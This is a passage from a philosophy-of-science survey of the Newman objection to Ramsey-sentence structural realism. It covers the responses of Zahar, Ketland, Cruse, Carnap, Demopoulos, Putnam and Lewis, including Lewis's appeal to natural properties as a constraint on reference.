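Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, agrees that the objection is a problem for Russell, who described the external world in purely structural terms with no observational vocabulary. But Zahar thinks the objection fails once the observational terms have fixed meanings. He uses a theory of the same form as the one about the well, and shows that its Ramsey sentence is equivalent to a generalisation with no theoretical terms. For the well, this generalisation is "Everyone who drank from the well gets a fever." A list of reports that particular people drank from the well and got a fever does not logically imply the generalisation, however long the list is, because someone not on it may also have drunk from the well. The Ramsey sentence therefore goes beyond the evidence, and what it adds is not a mathematical truth.

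Critics could reply that the generalisation is part of the theory's observational content. Zahar says they would then be claiming only that the Ramsey sentence follows from itself.

Zahar is right that experience can refute a Ramsey sentence, and that such a sentence usually does more than limit the number of things. Worrall took the critics to deny this, and his 2007 statement of their argument included the premise that any theory's Ramsey sentence is essentially a constraint on number. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, answers that this premise is false and that the objection never depended on it. Besides a constraint on number, the theorem requires an empirically correct model. The objection is that structural realism differs from constructive empiricism only by a claim about number.

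Zahar's argument has little force against that objection. Frigg and Votsis observe that even some instrumentalists, who treat theories as tools for prediction, believe generalisations about observable things. These instrumentalists differ from realists in what they believe about unobservable things. In the well example, the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to a statement about drinkers and fevers that does not mention germs, as the critics would expect. The complaint that the Ramsey sentence merely "follows from itself" applies only to cases like this one. Most Ramsey sentences still refer to unobservable things in general, and it takes a theorem to show how little they assert about them.

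Zahar also concedes that a theory is stronger than its Ramsey sentence, as in the case where the drinkers swallowed a poison and carried no germ. He thinks that no experiment, and no consideration of simplicity or unity, could ever give us a reason to prefer the theory. He may be right, but two claims can differ in meaning even if no evidence could favour one over the other. If "carries the germ" has a definite meaning, there is a fact about which drinkers carry it, and the Ramsey sentence leaves that fact out.

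Zahar and Worrall reply, more radically, that a theory can reflect reality as a whole without each of its terms referring to a separate thing. Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how it could do so without some term-by-term correspondence at some level. Even if it can, the reply does not specify what any particular word refers to.

### Which sets of pairs count as relations

The copying argument assumes that any set of pairs is a relation. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II*, Ketland lists this assumption among the technical choices a critic might question, along with how to formalise theories and define empirical adequacy. He believes the conclusion remains more or less the same however one makes these choices.

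The alternative to a full model is a *Henkin structure*, which has a list of permitted relations. "There is a relation" then means that there is one on the list. A short enough list can make a Ramsey sentence false. Suppose the only permitted properties of p, q and r are one that all of them have and one that none of them has, and the only permitted relations between events and unobserved things are one that always holds and one that never does. Then, whichever X and Y we pick from the list, either both events bear Y to something that has X or neither does. Since only one event clicks, the Ramsey sentence of the detector theory is false.

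But the list in a Henkin structure must also include every relation definable in the language, and one definition is enough to undo this result. Let e have Y to u exactly when e clicks, whatever u is, and let everything unobserved have X. Then a has Y to p, q and r, while b has Y to none of them, and the theory is true. The definition of Y uses only the word "clicks", which we had agreed to keep fixed, and doesn't list any pairs or name any unobserved thing.

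Other theories may need relations that are harder to define. Dewar shows in *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) that if definitions can name individual things and be as long as necessary, every set of pairs is definable and the structure is full again. Without such names, some sets remain undefinable in a world with symmetries, but Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi point out that such worlds are extremely rare.

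An effective restriction would have to exclude some well-defined relations, such as the one we just constructed from "clicks", because they are the wrong kind of relation. Ketland thinks the only escape from the objection is to say that only "natural" relations count. He adds that structural realists would then have to assume from the outset that the world divides relations into natural and unnatural ones, and he doubts that this is consistent with their view.

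### Relations between observed and unobserved things

Ketland's decision to turn mixed predicates into variables is more open to dispute. He was uneasy about it himself, because it splits ordinary relations such as parthood into several. A thumb is part of a hand, blood cells are part of the thumb, and molecules are part of the blood cells. In his framework these are three different relations, because the first holds between observable things, the second between unobservable and observable things, and the third between unobservable things.

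Pierre Cruse objected in 2005 that this division is unmotivated. According to Frigg and Votsis, he thinks a relation should count as observable if people can observe it in at least some cases, as they can with "larger than", and that it remains the same relation among things too small to see. On this view, the Ramsey sentence should keep such predicates fixed.

This makes a large difference to the detector example. Suppose "joined to" already has a meaning, so there is a fact about which events are joined to which things. Only "charged" becomes a variable, and there are eight ways to choose which things have X. The number that satisfy the theory now depends on how the world is:

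| Things joined to a (clicks) | Things joined to b (silent) | Choices of X that satisfy the theory |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | q and r | 1 (p alone) |
| p and q | none | 6 |
| q | q and r | 0 |

In the last row the Ramsey sentence is false, although there are enough things and the theory has an empirically correct model. The only thing joined to a is also joined to b, so no property can account for the difference between the two events. In the first row the theory determines exactly what is charged, even though nobody has ever observed p. In the middle row X must include p or q or both, but it may include r or leave it out, because r is not joined to any event.

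Fixing a mixed predicate can also make the question Newman used to test Russell, whether matter consists of atoms, nontrivial again. "Some things have no parts" is a substantial claim about the unobservable world if "part of" keeps its ordinary meaning. It becomes trivial only if we replace "part of" with a variable.

Ketland replies with another theorem. If the mixed predicates stay fixed, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model in which both the observational and the mixed relations match those in the world. He concludes that Cruse's proposal "achieves little", because relations purely among unobservable things are still constrained only by how many such things there are. Suppose the theory adds that charged things are heavier than uncharged ones. In the first row of the table, this requires only that p have some relation to q and r, and such a relation always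 exists.

Ainsworth proved a similar result for Cruse's own division of the predicates, in which an observable relation can hold among unobservable things. As Frigg and Votsis explain, a Ramsey sentence can then tell us something about unobservable things by stating which observable relations they stand in. It still conveys nothing about the unobservable relations among them. Dewar generalises the point, since whichever terms we keep fixed, the objection applies to the rest. He therefore calls the debate about mixed predicates "deckchair-shuffling".

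These theorems are correct, but "achieves little" is too harsh. Ketland is assessing whether structural realism is a distinct position, so it matters that some relations remain unconstrained. But narrowing 91 candidate interpretations to one makes a great deal of difference to someone who wants to know what a particular word refers to.

It is harder to explain how a mixed predicate gets its meaning. People learn "part of" from cases like hands and thumbs, not from looking at molecules. Newman had the same doubt about applying causal proximity inside an atom. Cruse considered counting as observable only those relations through which people detect things, but had doubts about the proposal. In the detector example, "joined to" can fix what "charged" refers to only if it already has a meaning for p, q and r. If "joined to" also gets its meaning from the theory, both terms become variables again,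 and p is charged in 47 of the 91 interpretations.

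## Friedman's and Demopoulos's own responses

Demopoulos and Friedman's 1985 argument relied on what they called a naive intuition, that people discover the structure of the world and do not stipulate it. They kept the intuition and concluded that knowledge of the unobserved cannot be purely structural. They also noted that one could give up the intuition instead, as many philosophers of science had done. Friedman later defended a version of this second option, which he found in Carnap's late work. Demopoulos kept the intuition and tried to explain how physicists discover anything about what they cannot observe.

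### The Carnap sentence

From the late 1950s Carnap treated a theory as two statements joined by "and". One is its Ramsey sentence, which he took to express all of the theory's factual content. The other, the *Carnap sentence*, is a conditional: if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the theory. For the theory about the well, it is

if there is some property that everyone who drank from the well has, and everyone who has it gets a fever, then everyone who drank from the well carries the germ, and everyone who carries the germ gets a fever.

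With T for the theory and R for its Ramsey sentence,

T is equivalent to R and (R → T).

T is logically equivalent to R and R → T together. T implies R, and R → T is true whenever T is. Conversely, T follows from R and R → T.

Carnap regarded the conditional as a stipulation about meaning: if anything plays these roles, the theoretical terms name it. A stipulation should have no consequences for who drinks and who falls ill, and this one has none. If no property fits, the conditional is true because its "if" part is false, and if some property fits, we can let "carries the germ" name it. Friedman (2012), in *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, reports that in 2008 Demopoulos himself defended the Carnap sentence as analytic on much the same grounds.

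The stipulation affects whether the theory is true in the case where the drinkers swallowed a poison and carry no germ. If "carries the germ" already had a meaning, the theory is false. For Carnap the term had no prior meaning, so the stipulation makes it refer to having swallowed the poison, or to some other property that fits, and the theory is true.

The two contradictory theories of the detector both had true Ramsey sentences, and each theory has its own Carnap sentence, which is supposedly a harmless stipulation. If we adopt both Carnap sentences, we can combine them with the Ramsey sentences to derive both theories, and so a contradiction. Carnap therefore has to say that "charged" or "joined to" means something different in each theory.

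### Hilbert's epsilon operator

Carnap also found a way to turn the stipulation into explicit definitions, using an operator that the mathematician David Hilbert had introduced in the 1920s. The expression εx F(x) stands for some thing that has the property F, if anything does. Its axiom is

∃x F(x) → F(εx F(x)).

A theory with several theoretical terms needs two steps, which *The epsilon-reconstruction of theories and scientific structuralism* (2015) sets out in modern notation. First the operator chooses a sequence of properties and relations that together satisfy the theory. Each term then names its own member of that sequence. If we chose a property or relation for each term separately, our choices might not satisfy the theory together. In the detector example, we can satisfy the theory by letting only p be charged and joining a only to p, or by doing the same with q. But if we take "charged"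 from the first solution and "joined to" from the second, a is joined only to q, which isn't charged, and the theory wrongly implies that a does not click.

The operator leaves open which suitable candidate a term names. Suppose everyone with a fever drank from the well except Ann and Bob. The property that "carries the germ" names must belong to every drinker, but it may belong to Ann, Bob, both or neither, so whether Ann carries the germ has no answer yet.

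Carnap wanted this result. In a 1959 lecture he said that a term's meaning should stay partly open so that physicists could add postulates later and make the same term more specific. If doctors add that everyone who carries the germ has a rash, and Ann has none, the definition now excludes her. Friedman uses Carnap's point to answer the complaint that Carnap cannot explain how scientists learn more about the same things. He admits that Carnap's remarks do not cover cases where scientists reject an old postulate.

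### Why Friedman thinks Carnap escapes

Friedman's *Carnap on Theoretical Terms*, made public in 2009 and published in 2011, argues that the Newman problem is no problem for Carnap. The 2012 chapter makes the same case at length.

Carnap let theoretical variables range over mathematical objects. A point in space-time is a set of four real numbers, and the electromagnetic field is a function that assigns further numbers to each point. The Ramsey sentence of a physical theory is then the claim that some mathematical objects are correlated with observable events in a prescribed way. Structural realists could still make a claim about how many unobservable things exist after Ketland's theorem, but even that claim no longer matters here, because there are always enough numbers.

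What remains is still factual, since the observable events might not fit it. Friedman adds that it is more than a list of the observations a theory strictly implies. If an object attracts iron filings, physicists infer that it is probably magnetised, and therefore that moving it near a wire will produce a current. The filings are evidence that the object is magnetised but do not prove it, so a list of strict implications would omit the connection between the filings and the current.

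Critics such as Stathis Psillos, a scientific realist, object that a theory could get every observation right and still be false, because there might be no electrons. Carnap, as Friedman reconstructs him, answers that such a theory would be true. If the Ramsey sentence is true, suitable mathematical objects exist, and by the Carnap sentence the theoretical terms name some of them, so the theory is true. On this view, realists who say that electrons exist and instrumentalists who say that the theory predicts reliably do not disagree about any fact. Carnap thought the only question left was whether to use a language with theoretical terms. He preferred to, partly because it is convenient. Without them, even "this object has a mass of five grams" would require a sentence containing every postulate of the theory.

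This defends Carnap's consistency, but it does not weaken Newman's argument. Friedman accepts that a Ramsey sentence has almost no content about the unobserved and denies that a theory should have more. When Demopoulos complained in 2007 that the Ramsey sentence, as Carnap used it, was "almost analytic", Friedman replied that the complaint rests on a realist intuition about what theories are for. The complaint does rest on that intuition, but Friedman himself had relied on a very similar one in 1985. Carnap's answer is also disappointing for anyone who wants to know what "electron" refers to, since he takes the referent to be an arbitrary mathematical object that fits the postulates.

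### Gogianu's objection

In *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, Gogianu considers whether structural realists can use Carnap's method while keeping the variables for real unobserved things, and finds that this only partly succeeds. Let a be the epsilon operator's choice from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. We know that a is one of the three, but we cannot say whether a = 1. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that their neighbours are twins may speak of "the neighbour across the hall with tiny black eyes", which has the form of a description of one person but fits two.

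Gogianu still credits Carnap with dissolving much of the problem, because the operator picks only things that satisfy the theory. That seems too generous, since Newman's unwanted relations were a problem because they also satisfy the theory. In the detector example, the operator picks one of the 91 ways to interpret "charged" and "joined to" without ruling out any of the others.

Adding postulates can't help much either if every theoretical and mixed predicate is a variable. If we take any interpretation that satisfies the theory and swap p and r throughout, the events and clicks are unaffected and the pattern is the same, so the new interpretation also satisfies the theory, however many postulates the theory has. The postulates can therefore leave just one candidate for "charged" only if that candidate includes all of p, q and r. Friedman thinks Carnap was open to the idea that a theory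 might one day determine its terms uniquely, as David Lewis hoped good theories would, but he notes that whether this is logically possible is closely related to Newman's problem.

None of this would have worried Carnap, who wanted the meaning left open, but it is a problem for a realist, who needs another way to tell the candidates apart. People can tell the twins apart by meeting them, and Demopoulos thought measurement gave physicists something comparable for molecules.

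### Demopoulos on measurement

The 1985 paper only hinted at a positive view. Demopoulos and Friedman doubted that any account of reference could respect the difference between discovery and stipulation unless it took the language of physics as the "ultimate parameter" within which words refer. On this view, "charged" refers to the charged things, and we cannot step outside physics to ask which set of things that is. If someone proposes that the word refers to p, a physicist can answer that p has no charge. That is a good answer for people who already use the word, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts that the word has a definite meaning.

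According to Friedman, Demopoulos's papers of 2003 and 2007 extended Newman's objection to Carnap's use of Ramsey sentences. *Three Views of Theoretical Knowledge* (2011) then identified a single "structuralist thesis" in Russell, Ramsey and Carnap. Demopoulos's last book was unfinished when he died in 2017, and Friedman edited it for publication in 2022. According to Ben-Menahem's *Review of William Demopoulos' On Theories* (2023), the book argues that philosophers had taken an analogy between physics and mathematics too far. Hilbert reportedly joked that geometry would survive if tables, chairs and beer mugs replaced points, lines and planes. Mathematicians welcome this freedom to reinterpret terms because it reveals what different subjects have in common. But a physicist who claims that atoms exist does not mean that something or other satisfies the axioms.

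Demopoulos (2017), in *On Theories*, took his main example from Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny granules in a fluid. The granules are visible under a microscope, but the fluid's molecules are not. Perrin found that at a given temperature the granules' mean kinetic energy does not depend on their size, their density or the fluid. He then supposed that the molecules have the same mean kinetic energy, w. This leads to Avogadro's number N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, because

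N = 3RT / 2w,

where T is the temperature and R is the gas constant, which chemists can measure without counting molecules.

Other ways of finding N start from different phenomena, such as the brightness of the blue sky and the radiation of hot bodies. Poincaré had once dismissed atoms as an "indifferent hypothesis", only a useful metaphor. In 1912 he cited a second method that gave about 6.5 × 10²³, surprisingly close to Perrin's result. He said that more than a dozen independent methods agreed, and he now held that people could see molecules.

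Demopoulos called this *theory-mediated measurement* and distinguished it from the common argument that a theory must be true because it predicts so well. The molecular theory had explained a great deal before Perrin, but many scientists still regarded molecules as convenient fictions. Demopoulos argued that they changed their minds when they could measure the properties of molecules in several ways that depended on different assumptions. Such measurements could give someone good reason to believe in molecules even if they seriously doubted the rest of the theory.

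The historical claim is open to dispute. Miyake and Smith (2023), in *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy*, hold that stable measurements of this kind became possible for molecules only after the late 1920s.

Agreement among measurements does not by itself defeat Newman's argument. The agreement of a dozen methods on the same number is a fact about instrument readings and calculations. If we write that fact into the theory and replace every theoretical term with a variable, the copying argument still applies. Demopoulos's account escapes the argument only because he does not treat all these terms as variables. "Kinetic energy" has a meaning for granules, and Perrin used it with that meaning for molecules. It works like "joined to" in the detector example when we keep that predicate fixed.

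Demopoulos made a similar point about the equations that Poincaré admired. Jacobus van 't Hoff found that the osmotic pressure of a dilute solution obeys the same law as the pressure of a gas, pV/T = constant, with nearly the same constant. If p, V and T were variables for unknown quantities, we would learn very little from the law. The discovery was important because chemists already knew how to measure pressure, volume and temperature. Demopoulos concluded that Poincaré's "true relations" are relations between known quantities, and that structural realists are wrong to cite them as examples of purely structural knowledge.

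But a physicist still needs a reason to use "kinetic energy" in the same sense for something nobody can see. According to Ben-Menahem, Demopoulos sees no sharp boundary between granules and molecules, which are less accessible but not different in essence. Perrin's finding that size makes no difference among granules supports extending the *value* of w to molecules, but only if the concept applies to them in the first place. In a review of *On Theories*, Halvorson observes that Demopoulos explains theory-mediated measurement mainly through history and shows no interest in a formal account. Halvorson leaves open whether such measurement differs essentially from Carnap's methods of linking theoretical terms to observation.

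### A listener who does not know the theory

In 1939, Carnap asked how a description of physics could teach a layman to apply it. Telling people that a symbol stands for temperature doesn't help if they don't have the concept. Carnap proposed to explain only elementary words such as "red" and "bright" directly, and to let the axioms connect the abstract terms to them. The layman would learn to make predictions, and Carnap thought that no other understanding was needed. Even physicists cannot translate the ψ of quantum mechanics into everyday language.

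This may work for someone who has never heard the word, but fails for someone who already uses it. Suppose the villagers have long used "carries the germ" for a particular infection, and a visitor then proposes the theory about the well. The Carnap sentence is now the factual claim that if any property links the well to the fevers in the required way, this infection does. If the water was poisoned, the claim is false. The visitor could make it true by giving the phrase a new meaning, but then the theory would no longer answer the villagers' question about who has the infection.

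According to the 1985 suggestion, newcomers must learn the language of physics before they can say what its terms refer to. On Demopoulos's later account, newcomers who understand what it means for a visible granule to have kinetic energy can follow Perrin's reasoning from granules to molecules without first accepting the molecular theory. Halvorson argues more generally that we understand new theoretical vocabulary only if we can explain it in vocabulary we already share. Perrin's readers already shared the term "kinetic energy", but Demopoulos offers no method for finding a shared term where none is available.

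## Restricting relations to natural ones: Carnap, Putnam and Lewis

Another way to pin down a theory's unknown terms is to leave them as variables but limit what the variables can stand for. In the detector example, 91 of the 512 ways to interpret "charged" and "joined to" made the theory true, but we counted them without asking whether the things grouped together had anything in common. We could instead let a variable stand only for a *natural property*, one that marks a real similarity among things, or for a relation that does the same for pairs. That might rule out most of the unwanted interpretations.

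### Carnap's "founded" relations

Carnap needed a restriction of this kind in 1928 because he wanted to state science using only the vocabulary of logic. He built up every scientific concept from a single relation, recollected similarity, which links two of a person's experiences when the person remembers one as like the other. He then eliminated the name of this relation too, by defining the relation as *the* one with a certain structure.

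As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, Carnap saw why this fails. If we shuffle the experiences and copy the relation across, we get a different relation with the same structure, so the structure doesn't pick out a single relation. Carnap's remedy was to count only relations that people can experience, which he called "founded", and to exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. Recollected similarity is then the founded relation with the right structure. To keep the definition within logic, he suggested that "founded" might be a basic logical concept, since it applies to every subject matter.

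Newman called it absurd to treat the "importance" of a relation as a basic feature of the world. Demopoulos and Friedman agree, and find it equally absurd to call Carnap's definition purely logical. They do not argue the point at length, but a good reason for it is that logical words like "and", "every" and "the same as" apply in the same way however we shuffle the members of a domain. Carnap introduced foundedness to distinguish a relation from its shuffled copies, so it cannot be a logical notion in that sense.

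This defeats Carnap's plan to use only logic, but not the restriction itself, which may still help someone who only wants to know what words refer to and is willing to rely on a fact about the world that goes beyond structure.

### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam generalized the problem in a series of works from 1977 onwards. He argued against realists who think that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test people could ever give it, might be false. Demopoulos and Friedman set out his argument roughly as follows.

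1. Take a consistent theory whose observational consequences are all true. Its observational terms already have meanings, and its theoretical terms do not.
2. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model. Choose one with as many members as there are things in the world. (Ketland's correction applies here too, so the observable part of the model must also match the observable part of the world.)
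3. Copy the model's theoretical relations onto the world, as in the proof of Ketland's theorem, and let each theoretical term refer to the relation copied for it. The theory is true under this interpretation.
4. Unless something makes this interpretation the wrong one, the theory is simply true.

Newman started from a structure, whereas Putnam started from a set of sentences, which usually leaves more undetermined. In van Benthem's example, the ordinary series of clicks and the longer one agree on every observational sentence but are not isomorphic. Logicians call structures that agree in this way *elementarily equivalent*. Isomorphic structures are always elementarily equivalent, but not the reverse. Demopoulos and Friedman therefore regard Newman's argument as formally stronger, because it shows that even a complete description of the structure does not determine the relations. They attach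 little importance to this. The more significant difference is that Newman was attacking one theory of knowledge, while Putnam was attacking the idea that words in general have definite referents that do not depend on what people can verify.

A realist will want to add a further condition, for example that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is *just more theory*. If we add the sentence about causes to the theory, the enlarged theory still has interpretations that give unwanted meanings to both "cause" and "cat". The same will happen with any other condition the realist puts into words. Putnam thought there was nothing else to appeal to, because "we interpret our languages or nothing does".

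### Lewis's answer

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis introduced the distinction between natural and unnatural properties and used it, among other things, to answer Putnam. He developed that answer in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), where he noted that Newman had anticipated the problem. Lewis observed that Putnam's argument needs no advanced logic and does not depend on the theory being ideal. It would show that almost any world can be made to fit almost any theory, provided the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. Lewis found this conclusion incredible. Since theories obviously can be false, he inferred that something besides the theory must limit what its words refer to.

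He then rejected the "just more theory" reply, because a constraint on reference requires an interpretation to obey the constraint, not to make a sentence about it true. If referents have to be natural, Putnam can reinterpret the word "natural" so that "all our referents are natural" is true of any groupings he likes, but the groupings will be as arbitrary as before.

Lewis admitted that this would not win a debate. A sceptic can always ask how the words of the answer got their referents, and a realist who repeats the answer seems to beg the question. But the answer may still be correct: "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." This seems right, and it shows that a constraint on reference is possible, but not that the constraint is naturalness, because a causal condition could also constrain reference simply by holding. Lewis said only that he was inclined to favour naturalness.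 He thought that causal links usually matter because speakers have them in mind, as when someone thinks of a thing as the source of a name.

The proposal came from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists in 1980 without being one himself. In Merrill's version a class of things is either eligible to be a referent or not, while Lewis preferred to treat eligibility as a matter of degree. He ranked the class of silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above *grue* things, which are either green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. He ranked the countless classes whose members have nothing in common far below all of these.

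Lewis held that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's theory true and assigning natural referents to their terms. People can still refer to unnatural things with some effort, as Lewis did when he mentioned the object composed of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He did not say how much weight naturalness should have relative to the theory's truth, and he accepted that this would leave some words slightly indeterminate.

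In the detector example, suppose that charge is the only natural property of unobserved things, and "joined to" is the only natural relation between events and unobserved things. As before, r is the only charged thing, and b, the silent event, is the only event joined to it. If X can stand only for charge, and Y only for being joined, the Ramsey sentence is false, just as the theory is. The relation we defined from "clicks" to get round the list of permitted relations no longer helps, because it is really a property of the event alone.

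The restriction rules out more if there are fewer natural relations. Newman expected, without proving it, that any reasonable class of favoured relations would contain one for every structure. Lewis expected natural properties to be scarce, since physicists seem to need only a short list of fundamental ones, but he did not prove this either.

### Billy and the Taj Mahal

In the detector example, naturalness makes a false theory come out false. It serves a different purpose when two interpretations agree about the truth of every sentence. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, J. Robert G. Williams (2007) first swaps the referents of two names, "Billy" and "the Taj Mahal". He then compensates by adjusting every predicate so that it applies to the Taj Mahal if it used to apply to Billy, and vice versa.

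| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Billy" | Billy | the Taj Mahal |
| "the Taj Mahal" | the Taj Mahal | Billy |
| "is a person" | all people | all people except Billy, plus the Taj Mahal |
| "is made of marble" | all marble things | all marble things except the Taj Mahal, plus Billy |

"Billy is a person" is true under both interpretations. Under the swapped one, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, which belongs to the class that "is a person" now picks out. "Some person is made of marble" is false under both, since the two swapped classes have no members in common. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. If we make the swap for all possible situations, not just the actual one, each sentence is also true in the same circumstances as before. So neither which sentences people accept nor when they accept them can favour one interpretation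 over the other.

The two interpretations differ only in how natural their referents are. To define the swapped class of "people", we need the definition of a person, a clause to exclude Billy and another to include the Taj Mahal. Every predicate that applies to only one of Billy and the Taj Mahal needs similar clauses, so naturalness favors the ordinary interpretation.

A sceptic could object that this depends on which classes we take as basic. Someone who started with the swapped classes would need extra clauses to define the ordinary ones. Counting clauses therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary classes unless some properties are natural to begin with. Lewis held that some properties are natural regardless of what language anyone speaks.

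### Measuring naturalness

Lewis left it to physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties, and gave mass and charge as examples. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of these. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, turns this into a procedure, using a language that contains only logical vocabulary and a predicate for each perfectly natural property. The score of any other property is the length of its shortest definition in this language, measured for example by the number of logical connectives. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then having both scores one, because the definition uses one connective. An interpretation's score is the sum of the scores of all the referents it assigns, and a lower total is better.

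Williams argues that this rule about language is not arbitrary, because it follows from Lewis's existing view of science. Lewis thought the laws of nature are the generalisations in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with information. But a theory can be made to look simple by inventing predicates for it. We could invent a predicate F that means "is such that all of physics is true", and then state the whole of physics as "something is F". Lewis blocked this by requiring that we compare theories in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties. A theory of what people's words mean is also a theory, so the best one should be simple in the same sense. The appeal to naturalness is then part of the ordinary preference for simple theories, and Lewis did not need to invent a separate rule to answer Putnam.

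This defines naturalness but gives little help in recognising it. For Lewis that is no objection, because people's words can refer to natural properties even if nobody knows which properties are natural. An interpreter who must choose between two candidates has a harder task, because the choice depends on current physics and on definitions that nobody has written down.

### An interpretation in arithmetic

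If short definitions are what count, the winning interpretation may be one that nobody intended. Williams describes the danger in his 2007 paper. Any consistent theory has an interpretation on which it is about numbers. One way to build such an interpretation, which goes back to the logician Leon Henkin, is to use the language itself as raw material. We number the names, so that "Billy" might refer to 1 and "the Taj Mahal" to 2. We then let "is a person" apply to the number of each name that the theory describes as naming a person, which includes 1 but not 2. (The full construction adds extra names and settles any questions the theory leaves open.)

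This interpretation makes the whole theory true. Its complexity depends on the language and the theory, not on what people are made of. The ordinary interpretation has to define a person in terms of particles and fields, and that definition gets longer as the physical world gets more complicated. Williams concludes that if the world is complex enough and the language simple enough, words will refer definitely to the wrong things. That is worse than the original problem, in which reference was indeterminate.

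The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, replies that this takes too narrow a view of how people use words. If O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge, his walk makes sense if the sentence is about beer but not if it states a theorem about numbers. Michael Morreau suggested that walking to the fridge might be a statement in an elaborate sign language, and so a sensible answer to O'Leary's theorem. Weatherson responds that he and his family left Lower Manhattan after hearing the mayor say that a hurricane was coming, and that nobody would go to the trouble of evacuating with a small child just to make a remark about mathematics.

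The reply succeeds against the arithmetical interpretation, but mainly because Weatherson considers what people do as well as which sentences they accept. It does not help with Billy, because the swapped interpretation gives every sentence the same truth conditions as the ordinary one and so explains everyone's behaviour equally well. Connecting sentences to action can establish that people are talking about beer and fridges rather than numbers, but not which word refers to which thing.

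### Whether Lewis held the view

Schwarz (2006) argues in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* that Lewis would not have been troubled by this, because he never believed the theory that most philosophers attribute to him. In Lewis's main writings on language, conventions govern whole sentences. People try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and expect the same of others. There is no separate convention for "London". A grammar assigns something to each word to work out the truth conditions of sentences, and if two grammars do this equally well, Lewis thought there was no further fact about which is the real one. Lewis opens *Putnam's Paradox* by warning that he will discuss the problem on Putnam's terms, although he thinks it would be better to start with thought and then move on to language.

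Lewis turns to thought in the last pages of the 1983 paper, where he discusses a puzzle from Saul Kripke. *Quadding* two numbers gives the same result as adding them if they are small, but always gives 5 if either is above a certain limit. If a pupil has never met numbers that large, what makes it true that the pupil intends to add and not to quadd? Lewis answers that adding is more natural, so by default it is what the pupil intends. Someone can intend to quadd, but only by thinking something that counts specifically in favour of quadding.

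Weatherson takes a position between Schwarz's and the usual reading. He thinks naturalness affects meaning only indirectly. It helps determine which beliefs are reasonable. We should interpret people as having reasonable beliefs where we can, and their beliefs and intentions then fix what their sentences mean. For example, someone who has seen many green emeralds has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that all emeralds are grue. We should therefore interpret the sentence "All emeralds are green" as being about green.

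This leads Weatherson to separate two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. Colours are not fundamental in physics, and things of the same colour may have little else in common, yet people can reasonably generalise about them from a few examples. Being an electron is fundamental, but people may need to know that before they can reasonably generalise about electrons. Weatherson concludes that the naturalness that matters for meaning is the kind that makes generalising reasonable. He allows that this may depend partly on how humans actually generalise. If it does, we can no longer expect physics to settle what people mean, and a mind that generalised differently might find different properties natural. Lewis denied that people make properties natural by taking an interest in them.

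Schwarz also thinks that a direct preference for natural referents would give words secret meanings. Suppose someone introduces "poiu" to mean "either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration". The members of the administration form a much more natural class on their own, so "poiu" might refer only to them without anyone realising it. The example is not decisive, since Lewis could say that an explicit definition outweighs naturalness, as it does for someone who sets out to quadd. But he never said how much evidence of this kind is needed to outweigh naturalness.

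The dispute affects how much of the original problem Lewis solved. As *Lewis on magnetism* points out, Putnam's paradox concerns whether a total theory can be false, and naturalness is meant to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true. On Schwarz's reading, Lewis explained how sentences can be false but had no deep account of what individual words refer to. That may be enough for a speaker who wants to know whether there is beer in the fridge, but not for someone who wants to know what each word refers to.

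### "Chair" and "fair"

Lewis acknowledged that most of the words people care about stand for things that are not very natural. People had words for cats, sticks and stars long before they had any for the properties of quarks. He explained that the correct interpretation is the one that does best overall, with naturalness as only one consideration. He thought that long chains of definitions connect cats and pencils to physics, and that arbitrary classes would need far longer chains.

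Nobody has produced such a definition, and Williams says he has no idea what one would look like for shoes, string or sealing wax. Matej Drobňák thinks that defining being human in terms of mass, charge and spin is at present a Sisyphean task, and he finds a definition of being fair or selfish even harder to imagine. He adds that philosophers generally see no obstacle in principle to such definitions.

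Even if the definitions exist, their length may be the wrong thing to compare. Naturalness gives plausible results in science. Williams mentions Newton's word "mass", which fits two quantities that later physicists distinguished. One of them, rest mass, is the same for every observer, and physicists now regard it as the more interesting, so it is reasonable to say that Newton was talking about rest mass. But if a stool had a shorter physical description than a chair, that would be no reason to count stools as chairs. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether a fair division gives everyone the same amount or gives more to those in greater need. Finding out which rule takes fewer symbols to write in the language of physics would not settle their disagreement.

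Williams considers three ways to repair the theory:

- *Count more properties as perfectly natural*, including those of biology and geology. This shortens many definitions, but it still leaves tools, furniture and moral terms to define.
- *Treat "more natural than" as basic*, without measuring definitions. We can then compare properties one at a time, but may be unable to compare whole interpretations. Suppose A, B and C each interpret "rock", "tree" and "human". From most to least natural, the order is A, B, C for "rock"; B, C, A for "tree"; and C, A, B for "human". A then beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none of them is best.
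- *Measure definitions in a human language*, such as English. "Chair" and "fair" then score well. But suppose the French use "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green. English has a short word for green and none for that range, so the theory wrongly implies that "vert" means green.

The last proposal comes closest to capturing what people mean by ordinary words, but it doesn't meet Lewis's main aim, which was to explain how words get their referents without assuming that any words already have them. The proposal assumes a whole language whose words already have referents.

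### Natural relations in a Ramsey sentence

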